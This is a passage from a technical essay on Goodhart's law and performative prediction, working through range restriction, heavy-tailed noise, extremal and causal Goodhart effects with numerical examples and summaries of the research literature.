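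The sensitivity ε is no better as an indicator. If the university always admits the top 1% by predicted quality θM, every positive slope selects the same students, so ε is 0 for these models. Suppose it instead admits everyone with a predicted quality above 1.645. With θ = 1 it admits 12% of applicants, whose average score is 2.34, and with θ = ½ it admits 1%, whose average score is 3.77. The average score alone moves by more than 1.4 when θ changes by ½, so ε is at least 2.8. Retraining still reaches θ = ½ in one round from any positive slope.

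Psychologists call this fall in correlation range restriction. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated a medical school that admits 20% of its applicants on the sum of a test score and school grades. The test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among all applicants but 0.37 among those admitted. Part of the drop came from adding the two criteria, because students with weak grades got in only if they had done well on the test. Cyril Burt, a British psychologist, had called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people who passed it.

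When selection is on the measure alone, a standard formula by Robert Thorndike undoes the effect. In the form given by Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, it is

ρ = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)),

where r is the correlation in the selected group and u is the standard deviation of M among all applicants divided by that in the selected group. In the example r is 0.30 and u is 3.2, which gives back the original 0.71. The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line and that the prediction error has the same variance at every score. Under those assumptions, a low correlation among the admitted students is no evidence that the test has become worse at choosing them.

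Retraining on selected data can make a model worse if the model cannot fit the true relation. In an example from Valdrighi and colleagues, a feature x is −1 for 90% of loan applicants and +1 for the rest, and everyone would repay. The model sets the log-odds of repayment to θx, with θ between 0 and a maximum B, so it cannot predict a high chance of repayment for both groups. With complete data, the best choice is θ = 0. But with any positive θ, the lender accepts only people with x = +1, all of whom repay, and retraining on them pushes θ to B. This is as far from the best value as θ can get, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The cause is a badly chosen model rather than noise, since retraining would not have changed a model that fitted both groups.

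### Noise with heavy tails

Normal noise is a mild case because very large errors are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied other kinds of noise. They kept M = G + noise, with the noise independent of G, and asked how M and G correlate among the top scores as selection becomes stricter. They called the effect weak if this correlation goes to zero and strong if it becomes negative.

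With normal noise the correlation does go to zero, but very slowly. In the university example it is 0.30 among the top 1% and still about 0.19 among the top one in a million, whose average quality is 3.5. A vanishing correlation is therefore compatible with an ever better outcome. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* takes account of this by classifying cases mainly by what happens to the average of G. An effect is benign if the correlation vanishes while G still goes to its maximum, weak if the average of G stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if G goes to its minimum. The word "strong" thus has a different meaning in each paper:

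| Goal | Independent noise | Correlation among top scores | Average G among them | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls slowly to 0 | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Uniform | Exponential | Reaches 0 | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform | Power law | Turns negative, then returns to 0 | Rises, then falls back to the population average | Strong | Weak |
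| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Approaches 1 | Rises without limit | None | None |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Turns negative, then returns to 0 | Ends at the population average | Strong | Weak |

Under a power law, the probability density of an error of size x is proportional to 1/x^k for large x, so huge errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. The results require k above 3, because otherwise the variance is infinite and the correlation is undefined.

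A correlation can turn negative even though the noise is independent of G because of how far people overshoot the threshold. If an error is known to exceed x, its average excess over x is x/(k − 2), so larger errors overshoot by more. For a high threshold c, the people of quality g who pass it have an average score of

c + (c − g)/(k − 2).

Suppose k = 3.5 and c = 4. People with g = 0 need an error of at least 4 to pass, and those who pass have an average score of 6.67. People with g = 1 need an error of at least 3, and those who pass have an average score of 6. Among those who pass, the worse candidates therefore have higher scores on average. With exponential noise, the average excess over c is the same for everyone who passes, so the correlation is exactly zero.

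When the goal also follows a power law, with exponent j, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the noise has the lighter tail (k > j), an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme G. If the noise has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation becomes negative, but their formula gives a negative correlation only if j exceeds k by more than 1. With j = 4 and k = 3.5, it gives a positive one. The effect can also appear very late, only at about the top one in four million in one of their examples (j = 7, k = 3.5 and little noise).

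*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves related results about the average of G without assuming a particular family of distributions. If independent noise has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, stricter selection eventually brings the average of G back to its value without selection. If the noise has a tail lighter than any exponential, as normal noise does, and the goal has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the average of G without limit.

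El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation in the whole population. For ρ = 0.9, this means accepting almost half of them. That is far too cautious as a general rule. In the university example it would rule out any selection, although admitting the top 1% raises average quality from 0 to 1.88. Even with heavy tails, a threshold on M never does worse than random choice if the noise is independent of G, because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of passing. The only harm from too strict a threshold is losing the gains that a moderate one would have brought.

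### Noise that depends on the goal

If the noise is not independent of G, selecting on M can do worse than choosing at random. Suppose half of all candidates have G = 1 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have G = −1 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. M and G then have a correlation of 0.53. Accepting everyone who scores above 1 gives an average G of 0.52. With a threshold of 3, equal numbers of both types pass, so the average G is 0, the same as choosing at random. With a threshold of 5, the average is −0.95, because candidates with G = −1 are more than 40 times as likely to score that high.

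Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved that this holds generally when the goal is bounded and the noise is normal. As selection becomes stricter, G approaches the value where the measure is noisiest, provided there is only one such value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case with power-law noise in which the average of G falls without limit, even though the noise has mean zero and the same variance at every level of G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* adds a case in which G is exponentially distributed and low values of G tend to come with large errors. Stricter selection then drives G to zero, its minimum. This happens faster when the noise has a lighter tail, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case.

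Dependence is not always harmful. If G and the noise are jointly normal, the same paper shows that the average of G above a high threshold c is approximately

c · (Var G + Cov) / (Var G + Var noise + 2 Cov),

where Cov is the covariance of G and the noise. The paper assumes that G varies more than the noise, which makes the fraction positive. The fraction can be negative only if M and G are negatively correlated to begin with, and then nobody would have chosen M as the measure.

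Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers, and found harmful cases in six. In those six, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than answers overall.

Minimizing the loss helps more in these cases than it did with normal noise, as long as the model is flexible enough. In the example with two types of candidate, a straight line would still rank people by M, but a model that can fit any curve would predict the highest quality, 0.59, at a score of about 1.7, and a quality of −0.89 at a score of 5. Selecting on that prediction instead of on M avoids the harm. But fewer than one candidate in 1,400 scores above 5, so a model fitted to a few hundred people would probably have no data there. Gui and colleagues make the same point about choosing the best of N answers, where a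 defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores hardly matters until N is around 1/δ. In their simulations, one kind of heavy-tailed noise still looked harmless at N = 512, the largest they tried, although the theory implies that the average of G must eventually fall.

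## Extremal Goodhart: pushing a measure beyond the data

A university that selects on a noisy score can only choose among existing applicants, but a deployed model can also move a whole population, sometimes to values of M that hardly anyone had when the institution collected its data. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relation between M and G is different at those values. The distribution map can describe such a shift because D(θ) can be any distribution. It is a separate question whether the assumptions about the map, above all a finite sensitivity ε, limit the damage.

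### A goal that rises and then falls

Suppose that a running club uses training volume, M, as a measure of fitness, G. More training helps up to a point, after which overtraining sets in:

G = M when M ≤ 2, and G = 4 − M when M > 2.

At first M is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The club then gives training volume a weight θ in its selection score, and every runner raises M by θ in response.

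| θ (also the average M) | Share of runners above 2 | Average G | Correlation between M and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | −0.02 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.83 | −0.85 |
| 4 | 98% | −0.02 | −0.99 |

At θ = 4 the runners train far more than they did at the start but are no fitter on average. The correlation has gone from almost perfectly positive to almost perfectly negative.

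If θ rises by a small amount d, each runner's volume rises by d and their fitness changes by at most d, so no point (M, G) moves further than √2 · d. The sensitivity ε is therefore at most √2 over the whole range. If overtraining did not exist and G equalled M everywhere, ε would be exactly √2. The same bound holds whether more training always helps or ends up harming nearly everyone. Sensitivity limits how far the data move, but it doesn't determine whether the relation between M and G still holds afterward.

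ε-sensitivity does limit how fast the goal can fall if G is in the data. Average fitness cannot change by more than ε per unit of θ. Between θ = 2 and θ = 4, it could fall by at most 2.8, and it actually falls by 1.2.

The accuracy of a retrained model does not reveal the problem either. A straight line fitted to the runners at θ = 4 has an expected squared error of 0.02, the same as a line fitted at θ = 0. Only a club that kept its old line would notice a problem, because that line predicts an average fitness of 3.8 at θ = 4.

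Some of the most common maps in the literature exclude this kind of reversal. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe location families, in which a new model shifts every data point by the same amount, which is linear in θ. The correlation between M and G is then the same under every model, so a simulation with such a map cannot show the reversal.

### A sudden drop

Now suppose that runners get injured if they train more than 2, so that G = M up to 2 and G = M − 4 beyond it. A single runner's G drops by 4 as soon as they cross the limit, but the club's average declines gradually, from 0.37 at θ = 1 to 0 at θ = 2 and −0.37 at θ = 3, because runners cross the limit at different values of θ.

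This variety also keeps ε finite. When θ rises by a small amount d, the share of runners who cross the limit is at most about 0.4d, and each of them loses 4 in fitness. With the ordinary movement added, ε is at most about 3.0. If the runners were more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the bound would be about 17. If they all trained exactly the same amount, a move from 2 to 2.01 would take everyone's fitness from 2 to −1.99, and no finite ε would bound the change. Whether the same drop in the goal satisfies the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues can therefore depend on how varied the population is.

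### What retraining can repair

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the model is too simple to capture a relation from cases where the relation itself changes at some boundary. Retraining handles the first kind much better than the second.

Overtraining in the first example can be a result of the crude model. About 2% of the runners trained more than 2 from the start, so records of 10,000 runners would include about 230 of them, enough for a flexible model to learn that fitness declines past that point. A club that fitted a straight line would see a correlation of 0.99 and have little reason to look further. But once deployment has moved more runners past 2, even the straight line changes. Suppose the club sets θ each season to the slope of the best-fitting line. Starting from θ = 0, the first three slopes are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.81, and they settle at 0.78, where 11% of the runners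 overtrain. Average fitness is then 0.67, which is better than at the start but well short of the possible 1.20. This improvement also depends on runners responding mildly to θ. If a unit of θ added four units of training, the first fit would already raise average volume to 3.8.

Data collected before a change of regime doesn't show the change. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, which readings in weaker winds would not reveal. If nobody in the club had ever trained more than 2, the club would learn about overtraining only from runners whom its own score had led to overtrain. Its next model would fit the new data, but only after those runners had been harmed.

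Data from before deployment can only partly reveal the change in advance. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) studies yes-or-no predictions that alter the chance of the outcome. Four constants describe the effect, and the learner knows each only to within an interval. If the lengths of these intervals add up to w, then however much old data the learner has, every learning method has a case where, at least half the time, its error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least w/4. For w = 0.2, that is five percentage points.

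For shifts that also change the features, Kirev and colleagues obtained a positive result under stricter conditions. The learner must know how the data will shift, and the shift may multiply the frequency of any kind of data point by at most a fixed factor. The runner example violates the second condition. At θ = 4, a training volume of 4 is about 3,000 times as common as it was at θ = 0, and the ratio grows without limit at higher volumes.

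### Judging models that nobody has deployed

An institution that can't foresee the shift can still experiment. Bandit methods, named after slot machines, look for the best of many options by trying them while keeping the cost of bad choices low. An ordinary bandit method learns only how well each tried option did. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, pointed out that deploying a model θ reveals more than this, namely the whole distribution D(θ). The institution can compute the loss of any other model θ′ on these data. The risk of θ′ on its own data then differs from this loss by at most

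Lε‖θ − θ′‖,

where L again limits how fast the loss changes when a data point moves. If even the most favourable value in this range is worse than what some other model is sure to achieve, the institution can discard θ′ without ever deploying it.

The biased coin shows how much a forecaster can learn from one deployment. Suppose the forecaster has deployed the stable model, θ = 0.25, with a risk of 0.1875, and knows that ε = 0.2 and L = 2. On the data from that deployment, another model θ′ has a loss of 0.1875 + (θ′ − 0.25)². Deploying θ′ would change the data, which could reduce this loss by at most 0.4 · |θ′ − 0.25|. For every θ′ above 0.65, this reduction is smaller than the extra loss of (θ′ − 0.25)², so the forecaster can rule out all of those models without deploying them.

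The method takes ε as an input, and too small a value can make it discard the optimal model. For example, a forecaster who believed that ε was 0.02 would discard every model above 0.29, including the optimal one at 0.33. The method would not correct this mistake later, because it never deploys a model that it has discarded.

The method is much weaker when the institution cares about the goal directly. If the running club's loss is −G, old data cannot rank the models, as with the hospital's loss of 1 − y, so the club has only the sensitivity bound. After deploying θ = 2, it can infer only that average fitness at θ = 4 lies between −1.6 and 4.0. To rule out θ = 4 as the best choice, it would first have to deploy a θ of about 3.5, where most runners already overtrain.

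A club that estimates ε from its own past can also be badly wrong. In the sudden-drop case, with runners who have a standard deviation of 0.1, practically nobody gets injured as long as θ stays at or below 1.5, and the data move as if ε were √2. The club would conclude that average fitness at θ = 2.2 must be at least 0.5, but it is actually −1.7.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions*, similarly object that ε is hard to measure in advance because it describes the whole map. Their method divides the possible models into cells, deploys one model from each, and subdivides the cells that look best. It does not require ε as an input, although its guarantees still assume that some finite value exists. It also identifies bad regions by deploying models in them.

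### Nonlinear and misspecified maps

The other option is to assume a form for the map and estimate it, but there is little direct evidence about which form to choose. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a distribution map from real deployments, so researchers mostly test their methods on simulated maps.

Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, asked what happens when the assumed form is wrong. Their procedure deploys a range of models, fits a simple map to the results, and then picks the model that would be best if the fitted map were true. They proved that the chosen model's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most

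2 × (misspecification error + sampling error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models, between the true risk and the risk under the best map of the assumed form. More data reduce only the sampling error. Halving that error takes about four times as much data, whereas halving the corresponding bound for the method of Jagadeesan and colleagues takes about 2,000 times as much for a model with ten parameters. In simulations where the true map had a quadratic term and the fitted map was linear, the procedure quickly reached a low risk and then stopped improving, while a search that assumed no form for the map improved slowly.

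One of their examples shows that the harm from fitting the wrong functional form is hard to predict. A forecaster announces a chance of heads, θ, and the true chance is ½ + μθ + ηθ². The forecaster omits the squared term and fits ½ + βθ, using announcements spread evenly between 0 and 1. If μ and η are both 0.1, the omission is harmless because the best announcement is 0.63 under both the fitted map and the true one. If η is 0.2 instead, the forecaster chooses 0.75, with a risk of 0.219, when the best announcement is 1, with a risk of 0.200. A more cautious experiment, with announcements only between 0 and 0.2, would lead the forecaster to choose 0.59, with an even higher risk of 0.235.

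The misspecification error is hard to use for extremal Goodhart because it covers models that nobody has deployed. If the running club tried θ = 0 and θ = 1 and drew a straight line through the two averages, it would predict an average fitness of 3.4 at θ = 4. Lin and Zrnic's bound would still hold, but the club could not calculate it. The same is true of a later result in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026), which bounds the distance between the chosen model and the optimal one by the degree of misspecification.

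One could instead choose the model with the lowest worst-case risk over a set of maps. Xue and Sun (2024) do this in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, where the set contains every map within a certain radius of a best guess. They measure distance from the guess by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if a map produces data that the guess rules out. If the club's guess is that G always equals M, no finite radius includes maps with overtraining.

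Allowing for noise does not change the club's choice. Suppose the club expects G to equal M plus normal noise with variance 1, and real fitness has the same noise around the rising-and-falling curve. A radius of 10 then includes the true map for every θ up to 4. But with the loss −G, the worst case lowers average fitness by 6.3 at every θ, so the club would still choose the largest θ it could. The radius is the same for every model, even though the real error grows with distance from familiar data. The worst case does penalize large values of θ in Xue and Sun's toy example, where the loss itself grows with θ.

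Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, observe that most earlier work relies on linear examples. Their method can fit curved boundaries between classes, and they define sensitivity, ε, by how much prediction errors change instead of how far the data move. Retraining converges if εC is below 1, where C is the weight the user gives to reducing errors relative to keeping the model simple. The user can therefore make retraining converge by lowering C, but a very low C makes the model nearly ignore the data.

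Knowing why people respond to a measure can help more than fitting a flexible curve to their responses. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) uses a labour-market model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury. An employer hires everyone whose test score exceeds a threshold θ between 0 and 1. Workers acquire a skill if the wage multiplied by the increase in their chance of being hired is at least the cost of acquiring it. Suppose an unskilled worker passes with probability 1 − θ and a skilled one with probability 1 − θ². The skill then raises the chance of being hired by θ − θ², which is 0.16 at a threshold of 0.2, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.16 again at 0.8. Raising the threshold therefore encourages training up to 0.5 and discourages it beyond that.

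An employer who had only tried thresholds up to 0.5 would have seen skill rise with every increase. Extrapolating in a straight line, the employer would expect higher thresholds to raise skill further. The method of Bracale and colleagues instead uses the share of workers who trained at each threshold to estimate how the cost of training varies among workers. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 give workers the same incentive to train, so the employer can use the result at 0.2 to predict the decline at 0.8 without trying the higher threshold. This works only if the threshold does not change how skilled and unskilled workers score. That assumption would fail if unskilled workers started drilling for the test once the threshold passed 0.7, and results from lower thresholds would not have revealed the change.

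## Causal Goodhart: acting on the measure instead of its causes

Workers who drill for a test raise their scores without gaining the skill that the scores used to indicate. This is causal Goodhart, in which an intervention raises the measure M and breaks its link to the goal G. The distribution map D(θ) seems like the right tool for this variant, because deploying a model is an intervention and D(θ) describes the resulting data distribution.

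### Observing a value and setting it

Observing that a variable has some value is different from setting it to that value. Suppose that a pupil's knowledge G determines the answers X that she writes in an exam, apart from luck, and that the answers determine her score M, apart from marking errors:

X = G + luck, and M = X + marking error.

Knowledge, luck and marking error are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Pupils whose own answers are worth 2 have an average knowledge of 1, because luck accounts for half the variance in answers. But if a teacher dictates answers worth 2 to the whole class, average knowledge stays at 0. Researchers in causal inference write the teacher's action as do(X = 2) and call the resulting distribution interventional.

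Perdomo and colleagues point out that D(θ) can be read as the data that result from setting the model to θ. Ordinary supervised learning does not account for the model's effect on the data.

The argument that D(θ) formalizes causal Goodhart then has three premises:

1. A causal Goodhart effect is a change in the relation between M and G that results from an intervention.
2. Deploying a model is an intervention, and D(θ) describes the data that follow.
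3. The data contain both M and G.

If all three are true, D(θ) contains the changed relation. The definition follows Manheim and Garrabrant, but a regulator can intervene without deploying a model, and many datasets do not contain G. The argument also shows only that the framework can represent the effect, the easiest of the three requirements to meet.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant's three interventions produce quite different data. As an example of intervening on the shared cause, suppose that a maths score M and later science results G both equal reading ability X plus separate noise, again with every variance equal to 1, and that a reading programme then brings every pupil to X = 2. A teacher intervenes on the intermediate step by dictating the exam answers, and on the measure itself by ignoring the answers and entering a score of 2 for everyone.

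| Situation | Average M | Average G | Correlation of M and G | Error of the best linear prediction of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause, before | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Reading programme | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Exam, before | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Dictated answers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Invented scores | 2 | 0 | Undefined | 1.00 |

Each intervention raises M by 2 and leaves it useless for predicting G, but only the reading programme raises G. The reading programme also lowers the prediction error, because pupils who read equally well differ less in science. A school that tracked only the loss of its retrained model would therefore see an improvement just as the maths score stopped helping to predict G.

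You cannot always tell from the joint distribution of M and G whether anyone intervened. If a school simply admitted pupils with a reading ability of 2, their data would look the same as the data after the reading programme, with averages of 2 and no correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant treat such selection as similar to extremal Goodhart. The two cases are very different for policy, because the programme improves every pupil's results and selection improves nobody's. The school could tell them apart only if it also kept records of the pupils it turned away. In the exam example the data do differ, because pupils selected for answers worth 2 know more than average and pupils who were given those answers do not.

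All of this assumes that θ causes the intervention. Windmills that slow the wind meet this assumption if θ is the rule for siting them. A teacher who invents scores does not, because the prediction model may stay the same when the teacher starts inventing them. The same θ would then produce real scores one year and invented scores the next, but a distribution map assigns only one distribution to each θ.

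One can repair this by making the teacher's action part of the model, so that θ consists of the prediction rule and the number k of points added to every score. The map then includes the manipulation, but on any fixed dataset the prediction error does not depend on k. The convergence theorem therefore no longer applies, as with the hospital's loss of 1 − y.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Missing data on G cause a more serious problem. Suppose that, as in the noisy test, a pupil's score M is originally G plus independent noise, where G and the noise each have variance 1. A selective school then gives the test the weight θ in admissions, and every pupil's score rises by θ in response. At θ = 1, scores are one point higher. In world A, pupils learned more, and G also rose by one point. In world B, they learned test technique, and G did not change.

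If the school also measures learning, the two maps differ. At θ = 1, the average of (M, G) is (1, 1) in world A and (1, 0) in world B. The old rule, M/2, predicts an average G of 0.5 in both worlds, which is too low in A and too high in B.

Even then, the usual summary numbers are poor guides to whether pupils learned or only practised technique. In both cases, the old rule's expected squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.75, retraining with an adjustable intercept brings the error back to 0.5, and the correlation between M and G stays at 0.71. The sensitivity ε does differ, but it measures learning as the larger disturbance. It is √2 when pupils learn, because each data point moves in both M and G, and 1 when they only practise technique.

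Now suppose the school records only a label derived from the score, such as whether the pupil reached a pass mark of 1. The pass rate goes from 24% to 50% in both worlds, and the maps are identical at every θ. The performative risk, the stable models, the optimal models and ε are also identical, because each is calculated from the map and the loss. No analysis of D(θ) can separate gaming from improvement here, even if the school tries more values of θ or tests more pupils.

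The school may not be able to determine whether the test score is a "causal" feature, because the question may have no answer. As *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) explains, people often change an observed feature through something unobserved, and one hidden route may affect the outcome while another does not. Students can raise their test scores through study or through technique, but both kinds of increase appear in the same column of the data.

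### Defining gaming and improvement

The distribution map leaves out why the data change. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction differs from other models of strategic behaviour mainly because it assumes that responses are smooth instead of modelling people's goals.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, supply the missing mechanism in two parts. An agent model says which features people change in response to a rule, given what each change costs them. A causal model says what those changes do to the outcome. The improvement that a rule θ brings about is then

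I(θ) = average outcome after people respond to θ − average outcome before.

The rule incentivizes improvement if I(θ) is positive and gaming otherwise. With learning as the outcome, I(1) is 1 in world A and 0 in world B.

If the school records learning, it can calculate this number from the map by subtracting the average G at θ = 0 from the average at θ = 1. The map therefore contains some information about gaming, even though it doesn't describe a mechanism. But the definition is crude. A rule that nobody responded to would count as incentivizing gaming, and an average gain of one point could mean that half the pupils gained three points and the other half lost one. Miller and colleagues also define improvement for people with given starting features, but this can't be calculated from the map because D(θ) doesn't link a person's records before and after deployment.

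Data from before deployment are much less informative. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that counts applicants' open-source contributions. Skilled programmers may contribute more, or contributing may make people more skilled, and the same data can fit both explanations. Let M be contributions and G skill, with the same normal distribution as in the noisy test. M = G + noise, with noise of variance 1, and G = M/2 + noise, with noise of variance ½, both produce this distribution. But an extra unit of contributions adds nothing to skill under the first formula and half a unit under the second.

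Avoiding non-causal features is not a reliable shortcut, because rewarding one can improve or worsen the outcome under the same causal graph, depending on how much effort different changes take. In another of the paper's examples, X raises the outcome and the outcome raises Z, but the rule rewards only Z. People can change Z directly, which does nothing for the outcome. If raising X and Z together takes less effort than raising Z alone, people raise X too, and the outcome improves. If raising both takes more effort, they lower X, and the outcome gets worse.

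The main theorem is that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge. Suppose we know which variables are directly linked but not which way the causal arrows point, and have a procedure that finds a rule with positive improvement whenever one exists. To find the direction between two linked variables, we treat one as the outcome and make the other the only variable people can feasibly change. If the procedure finds a rule, the arrow points to the outcome, and if it finds none, the arrow points away. Running the procedure once per link recovers every direction, which is not generally possible from observational data. The proof assumes that wherever there is an arrow, some change in the cause raises the average of the effect. This can fail, for example, if the effect is the cause multiplied by noise with mean zero.

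Miller and colleagues say that these are not hardness results as such. The theorem is easy to read too much into, because it concerns only a procedure that works for every choice of outcome and costs. A school that wants one good rule for one test needs to know much less, and it could find that out by trying the rule, but only if it measures learning. That trial would itself be a causal experiment, so the theorem's general lesson still holds.

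### Predicting only from causes

If people can raise a feature only by doing something that also raises G, they can't game it. This suggests building models only from the causes of G. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, worked out when this leaves the relation between features and outcomes unchanged. They divide the influences on a person's data into causal features, features that merely correlate with the outcome, and unobserved causes. They treat their problem as a special case of performative risk.

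Let learning be G = hours + interest, where interest is unobserved, and let the number of maths books a pupil owns equal interest plus noise. All variances are 1, and hours are independent of interest. Pupils who own b books have an average G of b/2. If every pupil buys one more unit of books, the average G for pupils who own b books falls by half a point, to (b − 1)/2. If every pupil instead studies for one more unit of hours, the average G for pupils who study h hours remains h.

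Horowitz and Rosenfeld show this in general. If the features are only correlated with the outcome, both the features and their relation to the outcome can shift, but if the features cause the outcome and are independent of its unobserved causes, only the features shift.

The independence condition matters. If hours and interest had a correlation of 0.5, pupils who study h hours would start with an average G of 1.5h, because keen pupils study more. One extra hour for everyone would still raise G by only 1, where the old relation predicts 1.5. The old relation would therefore overstate the gain from extra study, even though hours do cause learning.

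Causal features also do not protect against extremal Goodhart, since people may move to values that were rare in the old data. Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested this on spam data with simulated responses and outcomes. They made one causal feature helpful within its original range and harmful beyond it. A method that anticipated people's movements but assumed fixed outcomes appeared to be 91.2% accurate, but its true accuracy was 84.0% because it had pushed 7.2% of users from a good outcome to a bad one. Their own method, which estimates how outcomes change, reached 92.7%.

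In their data on card fraud, the same method raised accuracy from 78.4% to 87.8% and the share of good outcomes by 12 percentage points. But average welfare, meaning users' gains from the decisions minus the cost of changing their features, fell from −0.16 to −0.65. Whether this is a success depends on whose goal G is. Góis, Hegde and colleagues argue in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) that users can be better off once the long-term costs of gaming are counted.

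Góis and colleagues also proved that a causal rule can be perfectly accurate under some conditions. Suppose an applicant repays a loan if x + u is at least 0, where x is her financial position and u is a hidden factor equal to 1 or −1. For x between −1 and 1, the lender cannot tell who will repay. If the lender requires x ≥ 1 and applicants are willing to improve x by up to 2, everyone in the uncertain range moves to 1 and then repays, whatever their u. The applicants it rejects have x below −1 and would have defaulted, so the rule makes no errors. It also makes none if applicants are willing to improve x by more than 2. If they would improve x by only 1, the lender would reject some people who would have repaid.

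The theorem assumes that the uncertain range is bounded and that applicants can move out of it. It also assumes that x is the financial position itself. A lender usually sees payslips and bank statements, which are effects of that position, and an applicant may find it easier to forge a payslip than to earn more.

Kulynych (2022), in *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability*, shows that under one mechanism of performativity, a model may need no further retraining if its features form a Markov blanket of the outcome, a set of variables that, once known, leaves all others uninformative about it. Elsewhere he describes the features as those that directly affect the outcome. The two descriptions agree only in special cases, because a Markov blanket normally includes the outcome's effects as well as its causes. A test score is an effect of learning, so it could belong to the blanket,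 but its relation to learning changed in world B. Even a stable model can do harm, as in the radiotherapy example.

Retraining on a recorded goal can expose gaming, but it may also harm honest people. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies the advice rejected applicants receive about how to succeed next time. A software company might advise them to earn a master's degree, which would teach them something, or to be more active on the code-sharing site GitHub, where tools can generate daily activity automatically.

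Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants with busy GitHub accounts are qualified, and that the company interviews anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. If 100 unqualified applicants then automate their activity, only 80 of the 200 applicants with busy accounts, or 40%, are qualified. A refitted model that used only GitHub activity would reject all 200, including the 80 who are qualified. In experiments by König and colleagues, advice generated in two common ways often invalidated itself like this, while advice to act only on causes stayed valid in a wide range of settings.

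### What past data can identify

In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) ask when an institution's existing records are enough to learn the effect of a new model before deploying it. They assume that deployment does not change the features x, that it affects the outcome y only through each person's prediction f, and that the institution has recorded f. They want to know the average outcome for people with features x if the institution set their prediction to f.

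Take a school where a pupil's later grade is

y = ax + bf,

where x is an earlier grade and f is a predicted grade that influences how teachers treat the pupil. If the model has always predicted f = x, the records show only the sum a + b. Suppose that it is 1.5. The data fit a = 1 and b = 0.5 exactly as well as a = 1.5 and b = 0. If the school switches to a model that predicts f = 2x, later grades will be 2x in the first case and 1.5x in the second. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that this problem is general when f is a fixed function of x and nothing further is known.

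They found three ways around it:

- Random variation in the predictions. Pupils with the same earlier grade then receive different predictions, and the school can compare them. The comparison covers only predictions that had some chance of occurring. A lender would have to assign interest rates partly at random, which regulation may not allow.
- A model more complicated than the direct effect of x. If f = x + x² and the direct effect is a straight line, any curvature in y must come from the prediction, and the coefficient on x² equals b. But if the direct effect had a curve of its own, say 0.2x², the school would overestimate b by 0.2.
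- Predictions in categories. If the model only labels pupils "at risk" or "not at risk", a jump in later grades at the boundary reveals the effect of the label. To apply that result to pupils far from the boundary, the school must assume that the label has the same effect on them.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated performative effects on 200,000 census income records. When the predictions were a linear function of the features, a learner that used the predictions as an extra input did worse under a new model than one that ignored them. With added noise, curvature or rounding, the learner that used the predictions did about as well as one trained on the new model's own data. *Causal Inference out of Control* (2024) instead uses changes in consumption over time to estimate a digital platform's influence without randomizing the platform's actions.

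These results do not cover strategic classification, because people who game a classifier change their features. The method of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also excludes cases where one person's prediction affects another's outcome, such as when pupils compete for a teacher's attention.

Causal Goodhart poses a further obstacle that even a perfect experiment would not remove. Suppose an education ministry introduces the new admissions rule in randomly chosen districts and compares test scores. It will correctly find that the rule raises scores by one point, whether it is in world A or world B. Randomization identifies the effect of θ on the recorded outcome, which is still the score.

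The ministry needs another measurement of G. It could give 100 randomly chosen pupils a second test on the same material, in a format they have not practised. If that test is as noisy as the first, the average will be near 1 in world A and near 0 in world B, with a standard error of about 0.14, so 100 pupils would be enough to tell the two worlds apart. The second test would stop working as a check if it also started to count towards admission.

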